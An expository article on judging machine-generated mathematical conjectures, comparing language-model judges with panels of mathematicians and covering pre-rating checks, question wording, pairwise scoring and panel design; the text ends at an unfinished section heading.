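# Language models and human mathematicians as judges of conjecture quality

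## Why machine-generated conjectures have to be rated

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement put forward without a proof. For most of the history of mathematics, only people made conjectures, and they made them slowly. A mathematician noticed a pattern, thought it worth a colleague's time and wrote it down, so some judgment had gone into the statement before anyone else saw it. Computer programs have produced conjectures since the 1970s, and language models, which learn to write text, including mathematics, from very large amounts of it, now produce them by the thousand. In *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found 32 studies up to the end of 2025 that used such models to generate new mathematics, half of them from 2025.

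A generator is any program or model that produces conjectures. Nobody can read everything a generator produces, so someone or something has to decide which statements deserve attention. At present, two kinds of judge do this: a panel, which is a group of mathematicians who rate the same statements, and a model judge, which is a language model that receives a statement and returns a rating.

### Four true statements about graphs

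A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Suppose a generator returns these four statements:

1. In every graph, the smallest degree is at most the largest degree.
2. In every connected graph, the radius is at most the independence number. (The radius is the number of steps that the best-placed vertex needs to reach all the others. The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges among them.)
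3. In every cubic graph, where all vertices have degree three, the annihilation number is at most the edge-cover number. (The edge-cover number is the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex. For the annihilation number, add up the degrees from the smallest upward, stop before the sum exceeds the number of edges, and count how many degrees went in.)
4. In every bipartite graph without isolated vertices, the edge-cover number is at most the annihilation number. (In a bipartite graph the vertices fall into two groups, and edges run only from one group to the other.)

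All four come from Pastorek (2026), *AutoGraphForge*, which describes a program that proposes inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. They are all true, and a proof checker would accept each one.

The first is trivial. The second was worth studying when a program called Graffiti conjectured it, but Erdős, Saks and Sós proved it in the 1980s, so it is now a rediscovery. The third is a pointless special case, because the same short argument works for any graph whose vertices all have the same degree, not just degree three.

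The fourth conjecture is the one worth keeping. It needs the restriction to bipartite graphs, because the inequality fails for a triangle, which has three edges and three vertices of degree two, and so has an annihilation number of 1 and an edge-cover number of 2. The inequality is reversed for graphs whose vertices all have the same degree, so the two numbers must be equal when such a graph is also bipartite. Pastorek proved the conjecture in a few lines. Classical theorems of Gallai and Kőnig make the edge-cover number of the bipartite graphs in question equal to their independence number, and a bound that Pepper introduced in 2004 completes the proof. The theorem is not deep, and Pastorek does not present it as deep, but someone who works with these quantities learns something from it.

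### The checks that come before a rating

Automatic checks can do some of this sorting without a judge. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) ran three of the usual checks in a row and counted the conjectures that passed. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib, its main library of theorems. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 Mathlib files and asked for new theorems, "as many as possible", that were similar to the ones in each file but slightly varied.

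| Stage | Test | Statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | none | 12,289 |
| Well-formed | Lean can parse the statement | 10,950 |
| Not already known | the Lean command `exact?` finds no theorem, in Mathlib or among earlier output, that settles it at once | 4,130 |
| Not immediately provable | the automatic proof command `aesop` fails | 3,776 |

About 80% of the removed statements (6,820) drop out at the third row, and the last check removes only 354. Other projects rely on the same commands. *Beyond Correctness* uses both in a decision tree for determining whether a theorem is novel. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), the generator's instructions explicitly allow false statements, and `exact?` is used afterwards to test novelty. That test is narrow, because a statement two easy steps away from a Mathlib theorem can pass, and so can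 a textbook result that nobody has yet written in Lean.

None of these three checks tests whether a statement is true, and Onda and colleagues point out that the statements that pass may be false. They ran a proving model on 192 of the generator's topology statements, with 128 attempts at each. It proved 47, and 50 after further training. The other 142 are either false or too hard for that model, and the experiment doesn't show which.

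The missing check is a search for counterexamples, which suits graph theory well. Pastorek tested each candidate on 348,207 stored graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine vertices. The next tests used random graphs and search algorithms that try to build a counterexample. In one pass, these tests refuted 1,249 of 3,959 candidates. But how much survival means depends on which examples a candidate is tested against. In a larger experiment, five parallel runs left a total of 8,281 survivors, and counterexamples found in other runs then refuted 1,413 of them.

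Pastorek's check for known results is also stricter than a search for a match. It holds 559 known relations and solves a small optimization problem to see whether some weighted combination of them already implies the candidate. For example, the connectivity κ of a graph is the smallest number of vertices one must remove to disconnect it. Classical theorems put κ at or below both the smallest degree δ and the edge-connectivity λ, the same count for edges. The optimization step catches the average of these two bounds, κ ≤ ½δ + ½λ, which is true and might well appear in no textbook but adds nothing to the two theorems.

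After these steps, 6,522 conjectures remained. Pastorek took the 100 that hold with equality on the most graphs and classified them automatically. Of these, 49 were known results, 2 followed from a stronger survivor, and 1 had an unnecessary condition, which left 48. The 49 is hard to reconcile with the same paper's count of 33 known results among all the survivors. One kind of survivor is the statement that if the radius of a graph is at most k, then the graph is connected. This is worthless because the radius is defined only for connected graphs, but it cannot be refuted and was not on the list of known relations.

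The Lean pipeline of Onda and colleagues also generated and proved trivial theorems, such as the statement that the empty set is semi-open. A set is semi-open if it is contained in the closure of its interior, and the empty set is contained in every set.

Each check compares a statement with a finite stock: a library, a table of examples, or the repertoire of a proof routine. A generator that writes variations on existing theorems can therefore produce statements that fall just outside all three but are of little interest. In the LeanConjecturer experiment, a single Mathlib file containing one theorem yielded 412 statements, and 108 of them passed. The checks can also reject valuable statements. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes reformulations that add no new fact but shorten many later proofs. A strict novelty filter would discard such a reformulation despite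 its great value.

### From hand-written rules to 2026

People who build such programs faced this problem from the start. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon considered a procedure that lists every derivation from the axioms, and Gangloff remarks that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. Later programs therefore scored their output by hand-written rules. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) used such heuristics to decide what to explore next. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, discarded a conjecture if an accepted one was always at least as tight and sometimes tighter, and its successors also rank conjectures by how often they hold with equality. HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, combined several criteria of interestingness. Such rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they measure the form of a statement. When conjectures are ranked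 by how often equality holds, for example, the bipartite bound above comes 91st. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to evolve the scoring rule, and the evolved rules were better than hard-coded ones at leading a program to elementary number theory and finite fields. Many current systems use a language model as a built-in critic instead of a scoring rule.

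Proofs have become easier to produce in 2026. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, which Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, ranks among the most important open questions in group theory. Gowers added that models did not yet seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, but expected that remark to become outdated quickly. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed on 8 September. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) then discussed, in *After Math*, whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way people say chess is. If a model can settle a statement once someone has chosen it, choosing statements becomes a larger share of the work left for people. Gangloff likewise writes that selection becomes the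 bottleneck as generation becomes easier.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that models can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups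 is already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully.

Both sides want more than a verdict that a statement is true, so people who rate conjectures should estimate what mathematicians would come to understand by working on them. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, further argues that people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered. If that is right, choosing conjectures is more than a clerical task left over after the proving. If Nguyen is right, the standard itself will change, and a panel's ratings from 2026 may become outdated.

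### Interest, importance, difficulty, novelty and truth

A rater asked only "how good is this conjecture?" might judge its interest, importance, truth, difficulty or novelty. Interest is the rater's opinion of how much the statement deserves a mathematician's attention, and importance is the rater's opinion of how much would follow for mathematics if someone settled it. Truth is a fact about the statement. Difficulty and novelty are closer to facts, but difficulty depends on who is trying to settle the statement, and novelty depends on which library one searches.

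A statement often has some of these qualities and lacks others. Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, was one of the best-known problems in its area, but an OpenAI model disproved it in 2026. A filter that kept only true conjectures would have removed it. The statement that there are infinitely many primes is very important, yet Euclid's proof takes only a few lines. The conjecture that a particular 400-digit number, chosen at random, has an even number of prime factors is surely new and may be extremely hard to settle, but nobody would learn anything useful from the answer.

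Interest and importance are harder to distinguish, because raters tend to feel them together. Few results follow from Fermat's Last Theorem itself, as opposed to the methods people invented to prove it. Yet Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls being captivated by it at about eleven and learning a lot from trying and failing to prove it. The opposite case is a technical lemma that many papers need but nobody finds interesting.

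### Two standards for checking a judge

To find out whether a judge is any good, one has to compare its ratings with something. Researchers have used two standards.

The first standard is the ratings mathematicians give when asked. Any statement can be rated this way, including one generated an hour ago. Gangloff regards this as the weaker standard, since surveys yield stated preferences, from small samples, in answer to a question the researcher chose. Calling a conjecture interesting also requires no commitment from the rater, unlike working on it for a year.

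The second standard is selections, the recorded choices mathematicians make when they single out a result by listing it, naming it, citing it or stating it in a paper's introduction. Gangloff gathered these from Mathlib and from research papers. Their great advantage is that there are many of them, and people made them for their own reasons, with no study in mind.

But selections miss things too, as Gangloff acknowledges. A famous author's theorem collects more citations than an equally interesting one by an obscure author. Names go to whoever came first, even when a later version is cleaner. A curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. Good results go unnoticed as lemmas in long proofs or in papers that few people read, and some become interesting only decades later. The record also omits the reasons for each choice. Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different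 records (fame affects citations, teaching affects curricula), so a pattern that appears in all of them probably has another cause. That seems right for these distortions, but it is less reassuring about a taste for established material, which Gangloff notes that curators, reviewers and authors might all share.

New open conjectures have no history of selections, so this standard can only test a judge on older results, nearly all of them theorems with proofs. The published tests that use ratings have a similar gap. Most of them used theorems or competition problems and models from 2024 and 2025, so we have to assume that their findings also hold for open conjectures and current models.

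### Correlation, R² and AUROC

Three numbers recur in these comparisons. In a made-up example, a model judge and a panel each rate five theorems from 0 to 10, and a curated list includes two of the five.

| Theorem | Model rating | Panel average | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | yes |
| B | 8 | 6 | no |
| C | 6 | 4 | yes |
| D | 5 | 3 | no |
| E | 2 | 0 | no |

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. With x for the model's ratings, y for the panel's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

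r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Here the model's rating is always exactly two points above the panel's, so r = 1.

R² measures how close the model comes to the panel's actual numbers:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − x)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

The model's ratings are off by 2 for all five theorems, so the squared errors add up to 20. The panel's ratings average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 9 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 30. R² is therefore 1 − 20/30, or about 0.33. If the model's ratings had all been three points too high, R² would be −0.5, which is worse than giving every theorem a 4, but the correlation would still be 1. Some authors report the squared correlation as R², which would be 1 for this table, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

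Selections are yes-or-no records, and the usual measure for them is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly drawn selected item above a randomly drawn unselected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing it by hand means checking every pair of one selected and one unselected theorem. A, with a 9, scores above B, D and E. C, with a 6, scores below B and above D and E. The model gets five of the six pairs right, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

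AUROC does not depend on how rare the selected items are. Adding a thousand copies each of B, D and E to the table leaves it at 0.83, even though more than a thousand unselected theorems then rank above C.

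## Wording the question and choosing the scale

Correlation, R² and AUROC are all computed from ratings. Before collecting those ratings, a researcher has to decide which quality to ask about, what form the answer should take, how much to show the rater and, for a model judge, how to turn the output into a number. Each decision can change a conjecture's rating.

### Which quality to ask about

Raters may interpret "How interesting is this conjecture?" in different ways, even though it is a natural question and mathematicians often use the word. Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, searched 5,087 mathematics preprints and found 4,423 uses of "interesting" and 6,501 of "important". These words described far more than the definitions, theorems and proofs that philosophers of mathematics mostly write about. Someone who calls a conjecture interesting might mean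 the statement itself, the objects in it, the question it grew out of, or a method that might settle it.

One word of praise can cover several judgments. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 225 mathematicians to think of a proof and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The answers varied along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Neither "beautiful" nor "elegant" correlated strongly with "simple". Although the study was about proofs, utility is close to what a rater of conjectures would call importance, and intricacy is close to difficulty.

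The reasons behind a rating vary too, and two people could give a problem the same score for entirely different reasons. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) gave 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad a list of eleven possible reasons for finding a problem interesting. These included a natural statement, a surprising result, a link to other areas and an elegant solution.

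A researcher can define "interestingness" or deliberately leave it open. In a separate experiment, Mishra and colleagues left it open, telling 63 crowdsourced participants who rated school competition problems to interpret the word however they wished. Sa's doctoral thesis offers some support for this choice. Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree in their judgments of mathematical beauty but seem to disagree about the criteria. If interestingness works the same way, a definition could cause disagreement about criteria among people who would have given similar ratings. The drawback of leaving the word undefined is that nobody can tell afterwards what the score measured, and a panel and a model judge may reach similar scores for different reasons. This seems a more serious problem than disagreement over criteria when someone will use the scores to choose conjectures.

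Gangloff's prompt for a model judge mixes interest with importance. It asks "how mathematically interesting" a result is, then explains this as how "significant or central" mathematicians would consider it, which is closer to importance. The mixture may do no harm when the goal is to predict which theorems mathematicians single out. For a new conjecture, it would be safer to ask two questions, because a statement that is high on one quality and low on the other could otherwise get a middling score. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues asked about difficulty on a separate scale, which let them check how closely it tracked interest.

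Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, describe two experiments from 2011 in which mathematicians judged a visual argument. More of them said yes when asked whether the argument proved the claim than when asked whether it was a proof of the claim. A panel of mathematicians and a model judge should therefore get the same text, because otherwise any gap between their ratings may come from the wording.

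### Scores out of ten and choices between two

The simplest form of answer is an absolute score. Each rater reads a statement once and gives it a number. The researcher can add new statements at any time and set a cut-off score. But people use scales differently. If one mathematician gives three conjectures 9, 7 and 5 and another gives them 5, 3 and 1, they rank the conjectures in the same order but disagree about whether any of them is good.

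Studies with absolute scales have tended to find disagreement. In 1990 David Wells asked readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to rate the beauty of 24 theorems from 0 to 10, and the 68 replies showed little consensus. In 2016 Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians about a celebrated proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem (if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them). On the aesthetic scale, 60.4% rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% above it.

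Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, suspected that the scales were to blame. They showed mathematicians two equations at a time and asked only which was more beautiful. Each person made 20 such choices from a pool of 20 equations. The researchers split each group of 24 mathematicians, one British and one Chinese, into random halves, computed a score for every equation from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.72 in both groups, and the scores from the two full groups correlated at 0.85. When 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs instead of equations, the correlation was 0.64. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, used the same method to ask 38 mathematicians which proofs of a single proposition explained it better.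 They found extremely high agreement.

This is decent evidence that pairwise comparisons work, but weaker evidence that absolute scores fail. The 0.72 comes from comparing the pooled choices of twelve people with those of twelve others, and pooled results can be stable even when any two individuals often disagree. The 2016 figures describe how much individuals' scores varied for a single proof. Settling the matter would require giving the same people the same statements in both formats.

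### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Sa and colleagues used. It gives every item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Suppose 15 mathematicians compare three conjectures, two at a time, and choose as follows.

| Pair | Result | Share |
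|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 10 of 15 | 2/3 |
| B against C | B wins 10 of 15 | 2/3 |
| A against C | A wins 12 of 15 | 4/5 |

The first row gives a/(a + b) = 2/3, so a = 2b. The second row likewise gives b = 2c. Setting c = 1 makes the strengths 4, 2 and 1. The model predicts that A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5, which matches the third row. Real counts rarely fit exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

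The first two rows of the example were enough to predict the third, so judges don't have to compare every pair. This matters more for longer lists, since 20 statements make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Each group of 24 mathematicians in the equation study made 480 choices, or about two and a half per pair.

Published scores are usually logarithms of strengths, so they can be negative. Among the British mathematicians, Euler's identity came first with a score of 2.391, and Stokes's theorem came second with 1.147. The difference is 1.244, so the ratio of their strengths is e^1.244, or about 3.5. The model therefore gives Euler's identity a 78% chance of winning a comparison with Stokes's theorem.

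The model assumes that a single quality explains all the choices. Suppose A had beaten C only 6 times out of 15. Majorities would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because different pairs made raters think of different qualities. No set of strengths can reproduce all three preferences. A would have 16 wins out of 30, B 15 and C 14, so the fitted strengths would be nearly equal, and a reader who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the raters had almost no preferences.

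A more practical weakness is that the strengths are only relative. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 predict the same choices as 4, 2 and 1, so they don't show whether any of the three conjectures deserves attention. If a generator returns a hundred dull statements, one of them will still rank first. The remedy is to include some statements whose worth is already clear, such as a trivial inequality and a conjecture that specialists have worked on, and see where the new ones rank relative to them.

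A rater can also put a whole list in order. Ranking ten statements gives 45 pairwise comparisons in one task, but the rater has to keep all ten in mind and separate some that seem equally good. Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues (2021) made this easier by having undergraduates sort 64 equations into nine piles of fixed sizes. With machine-generated conjectures, direct comparison is most useful for near-duplicates. Gangloff recommends it for choosing among close variants of one theorem, which are likely to get almost the same score when rated separately.

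### What the rater gets to see

Researchers can show the bare statement, add definitions and known cases, or include a proof if there is one.

Showing raters only the bare statement takes little work, and every conjecture has one. But a rater who doesn't know the terms can only react to how the statement looks. The bipartite bound from the opening examples uses the annihilation number, which few mathematicians know. Even with the definition, they might not see why the bound is restricted to bipartite graphs unless they are also told that the triangle is a counterexample to the general version.

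Research on equations suggests that understanding affects ratings. Sa and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Zeki and colleagues in which 15 mathematicians gave higher beauty ratings to the equations they understood better. In their own study, Sa and colleagues supplied a short description with each equation. The number of words in the description did not predict the equation's score, but the length of the equation did. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters went with a drop of 0.89 in the score, nearly a quarter of the whole range. With only twenty equations, the study can't show that length caused the drop. Still, it seems wise to write all the conjectures in one notation and keep definitions outside the statement, so that a conjecture doesn't look worse because its terms needed explaining.

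A proof gives a judge information that the statement lacks. Gangloff gave a model judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 2024, about 24,000 theorems from Mathlib with their proofs. Its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than when it saw only the statements, on each of three records of what mathematicians single out. The Olympiad contestants also cared about solutions. Five of the eleven reasons that Mishra and colleagues offered them concern the solution, and the three they ticked most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

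An open conjecture has no proof, so a judge that did well on theorems when shown their proofs may do worse on conjectures. One could first ask a proving model for a proof and then rate the statement and proof together, but that uses the computation the rating was meant to save. And if only some statements come with proofs, their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. The Olympiad survey has a similar problem, because contestants could choose whether to look at the solution before rating.

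### Why names stay hidden

Gangloff replaced each theorem's name with a placeholder before showing the theorem to the model. A model that reads a name such as Mathlib's `fermat_little` may rate the theorem's fame instead of its content.

Mathematicians respond to such cues as well. Inglis and Aberdein asked research mathematicians to read the Sylvester–Gallai proof and rate it with a short list of adjectives, four of which made up an aesthetic score between 4 and 20. A random half also saw a note that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Pure mathematicians gave an average aesthetic score of 12.69 with the note and 10.55 without it. Applied mathematicians and statisticians showed no such effect (10.43 with the note and 10.81 without), probably because the book means less to them. The note did not detectably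 change ratings of intricacy, precision or utility, so it seems to have affected the sense of beauty rather than the general opinion of the proof. Inglis and Aberdein also cite a 2009 study in which mathematical arguments were more persuasive when attributed to a noted mathematician.

If a leading number theorist thought a conjecture worth publishing, that is a reason to take it seriously, but a rater who relies on the author's name is repeating a judgment that somebody has already made. Newly generated conjectures have no earlier judgment to repeat. Raters who learn that a program wrote a conjecture may also rate it lower or higher for that reason, so Mishra and colleagues did not tell participants when a language model had written a problem.

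Judges can recognize a famous problem even when the question leaves out its name. Mathematicians and language models will both recognize Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, from the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for n > 2.

### Turning a model's answer into a number

In the prompt, Gangloff tells the model that it is an expert research mathematician, shows it a result from Mathlib, and asks how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result. The requested answer is a single digit, from 0 for "a routine technical lemma" to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem".

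The plainest method would be to record the digit. The drawback is that ten possible answers leave thousands of theorems tied. But a language model computes more than the digit it prints. It produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gangloff takes the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps those that are digits, and computes

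score = Σ d · p(d) / Σ p(d),

where p(d) is the probability of the digit d. The division corrects for probability that went to tokens other than digits. Gangloff credits the idea to Liu and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to grade machine-written text.

Here are invented probabilities for two conjectures, P and Q.

| First token | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
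| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| not a digit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most probable digit is 4 in both columns, so both conjectures would receive a 4. For P the weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.2, and dividing by 0.9 gives 3.56. For Q it is 0.15 + 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 4.15, which gives 4.61. The averages differ because most of the remaining probability is below 4 for P and above 4 for Q.

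The average can also hide how spread out the model's probabilities are. If a model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the score is 4, the same as for a statement that is certain to get a 4. Someone looking for unusual conjectures might want to read the first kind, so it makes sense to store the whole distribution.

This method doesn't work with providers that do not release the probabilities, or with reasoning models, which write a long chain of text before the digit. The alternative is to ask the same question many times and average the answers. Mishra and colleagues collected 20 answers per problem from most of their models. With 20 answers, the averages for P and Q would each have a standard error of about 0.19, small enough to tell the two apart.

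Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. At a temperature of 1.0, answers appear in proportion to the model's probabilities, and their average approaches Gangloff's score. At 0.3, which Mishra and colleagues also tried, the most likely answers largely replace the others. P and Q would then average about 3.72 and 4.32, so the gap between them would shrink from 1.05 to 0.60.

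### Whose opinion the model reports

The prompts from these two projects differ in more than the number of points on the scale.

| Prompt | Scale | Meaning of the ends | Whose opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff, Mathlib theorems | 0–9 | routine technical lemma; famous landmark theorem | working mathematicians' |
| Mishra and colleagues, school competition problems | 0–100 | not stated | the rater's own |
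| Mishra and colleagues, Olympiad problems | 0–7 | least and most interesting problem the rater has ever seen | the rater's own |

A scale from 0 to 100 allows fine distinctions, so repeated answers can separate similar statements without token probabilities. It works poorly with the first-token method because some models write 47 as two tokens, and a first token of 4 could then begin 4, 40 or 47. If the question doesn't describe the ends of the scale, two raters who agree about a statement may score it differently, for example 60 and 80.

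Gangloff's scale describes its ends, but in terms that suit theorems with an established reputation. A new conjecture cannot be a famous landmark theorem, so a model that takes the wording literally should score every new conjecture closer to 0. The line introducing the statement as a result from Mathlib would also be false. For conjectures, one could describe the ends by what a mathematician might do, for instance from "not worth reading twice" to "worth a year of a specialist's time".

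The last column matters most when someone compares a model with people. A model that receives Gangloff's question has to forecast what a community thinks, and that forecast can be right or wrong. With the 0–100 prompt, the model gives its own opinion, and it isn't mistaken if it finds a problem dull that most people enjoy. Asking for a forecast is better if the model is meant to stand in for a panel, but the model may answer by recalling how well known a result is. Neither project asked the same model both questions about the same statements, so their results don't show how much the difference matters.

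A prompt that asks a model to forecast a panel's opinion also has to describe the people on the panel. "Working mathematicians" includes analysts and topologists who will never need an annihilation number, so a model that forecasts their average opinion of the bipartite bound should give it a low score. The same model should give a higher score when asked to forecast the opinion of graph theorists who study such bounds.

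## Running a panel of mathematicians: cost and disagreement

A researcher can prompt a model to predict the opinion of any group of mathematicians, but getting the group's real opinion means finding the right people, taking up hours of their time and deciding what to do when they disagree. Most of the evidence on how much mathematicians disagree comes from studies of equations, proofs and known theorems. They could disagree more about open conjectures, which have no proof or later uses to judge by.

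### Choosing the raters

Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, counted university researchers and schoolteachers from primary level upward as experts for a survey on geometry. That makes sense because schools teach geometry, but the natural raters for a research conjecture are the people who might work on it.

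Seniority seems to have little effect on ratings. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), the 112 mathematicians who rated the Sylvester–Gallai proof included 47 doctoral students, 12 postdocs and 52 faculty members, and career stage did not predict their ratings. Sa and colleagues also gave their pairs of equations to 81 British undergraduates, whose scores correlated at 0.78 with those of British mathematicians. But that proof is elementary, and most of the equations were famous. Someone who rates a new bound has to notice whether it follows from an old one, and few undergraduates could do that. Doctoral students in the right area look like a sensible way to save money.

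A researcher can match conjectures to raters using the American Mathematical Society's subject classification, which both of these teams asked participants to pick from. The codes are coarse, so it also helps to ask raters how well they understood each statement, as Zeki and colleagues did for equations on a scale from 0 to 3. The researcher can then exclude ratings from people who didn't understand the statement, which otherwise look the same as ratings from people who found it dull.

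### Setting up the ratings

Pastorek's final classification left 48 conjectures about graphs. If ten graph theorists each rated all 48, plus five repeats and three planted trivial statements, each would give 56 ratings. At ten minutes per rating, that would take nine hours and twenty minutes per person, or about 93 hours for the panel.

The raters work alone and see the statements in different random orders. They don't see the generator's name, any model's score or one another's answers. Hiding the source matters because a prestigious source can raise a rating, as the experiment with *Proofs from THE BOOK* showed.

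When everyone rates every conjecture, generous raters don't distort the ranking, because they raise all the scores equally. When the list is too long for that, each person rates only part of it, and a conjecture can rank higher just because it was assigned to generous raters. One precaution is to have everyone rate some of the same statements, and to use those ratings to adjust each person's scores.

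The repeated conjectures test whether raters agree with themselves. Raters should see them again only after a week or more, because a rater who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

The planted statements catch raters who are not reading. One could be "In every graph, the smallest degree is at most the largest degree." A rater who gives this 7 out of 10 for interest has either skimmed it or misread the scale. Inglis and Aberdein took a similar precaution by including "careless", "crude", "flimsy" and "shallow" in their list of adjectives, partly so that participants would not choose "very accurate" for every one.

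Researchers should decide before the ratings arrive which answers to the planted items will exclude a rater, since it is tempting afterwards to exclude people with inconvenient opinions. They should also leave the trivial statements out of any calculation of agreement. Everyone agrees that these are worthless, so including them makes a panel look more consistent than it is on the conjectures being studied.

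### What surveys of mathematicians have found

Wells (1990) polled readers about 24 theorems in *Are these the most beautiful?* Euler's identity, the polyhedron formula and the infinity of primes all scored well, but other well-regarded theorems did not. According to Sa and colleagues, readers marked some theorems down for lacking a simple, succinct proof and others for being too simple. Wells also wondered whether social influence explained the winners' scores. If it did, agreement about famous theorems is a poor guide to agreement about new conjectures, which have no reputation yet.

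To see who disagreed with whom, Inglis and Aberdein used a statistical procedure that groups people with similar answers. It put the 112 raters of the Sylvester–Gallai proof into three clusters.

| Raters | Aesthetics | Intricacy | Precision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | high | low | high | high |
| 25 | low | low | low | high |
| 36 | very low | low | low | low |

Procedures of this kind produce groups whether or not distinct ones exist, so the three groups here may not reflect three schools of taste. The consistency of people's answers is better evidence that they meant what they said. The aesthetic score was based on four adjectives, "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items, was 0.88 for these four, where 0.7 is the usual minimum. Careless clicking would not produce such consistency, because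 it would not make people who found the proof ingenious more likely to find it striking too.

Research area did not predict the ratings either. Applied mathematicians and statisticians found the proof somewhat more intricate than pure mathematicians did (10.2 against 8.6 on a scale from 4 to 20) and somewhat less useful (10.5 against 12.4), but neither gap was statistically significant. These two groups made up only 17% of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

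Inglis and Aberdein aimed these results at philosophers who present a proof as obviously beautiful or explanatory and expect readers to agree. People who build conjecture generators do much the same when they pick a few outputs and call them interesting. They may be right, but one person's verdict is weak evidence of what another would think.

Quaresma and Graziani's survey, *Towards a structural analysis of interesting geometric theorems* (2026), is closer to the problem of rating conjectures because it asks about the interest of statements. According to Gangloff, it yielded six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. Only some of these apply to a new conjecture, which has no history and has not yet been useful to anyone.

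Quaresma and colleagues published a plan for such a survey in 2024. In the first questionnaire, experts name at least five interesting theorems in geometry and five uninteresting ones, and give at least five adjectives to explain each choice. In the second, different experts judge whether theorems taken from the first are interesting and rate how strongly they agree that a given characteristic is the reason.

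Lists of theorems that experts consider dull are rare, and the first questionnaire produces one. Only the second questionnaire can measure agreement, because everyone answers about the same theorems instead of choosing their own. The early invitations went to a narrow group, the steering committee and authors at a 2023 conference on automated deduction in geometry, although the plan was to widen it.

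Quaresma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for surveying experts. Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program recognizes interesting theorems. This is true but proves less than they suggest, because it leaves open whether a program could rate conjectures one at a time. By the same theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever accepts a statement shorter than 50 symbols, yet anyone can count the symbols in a given statement. They also give a stronger, practical reason. Existing filters, such as the number of symbols in a formula or steps in its derivation, are their designers' guesses, and nobody had validated them against the opinions of a large group of experts.

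### When two committees judge the same work

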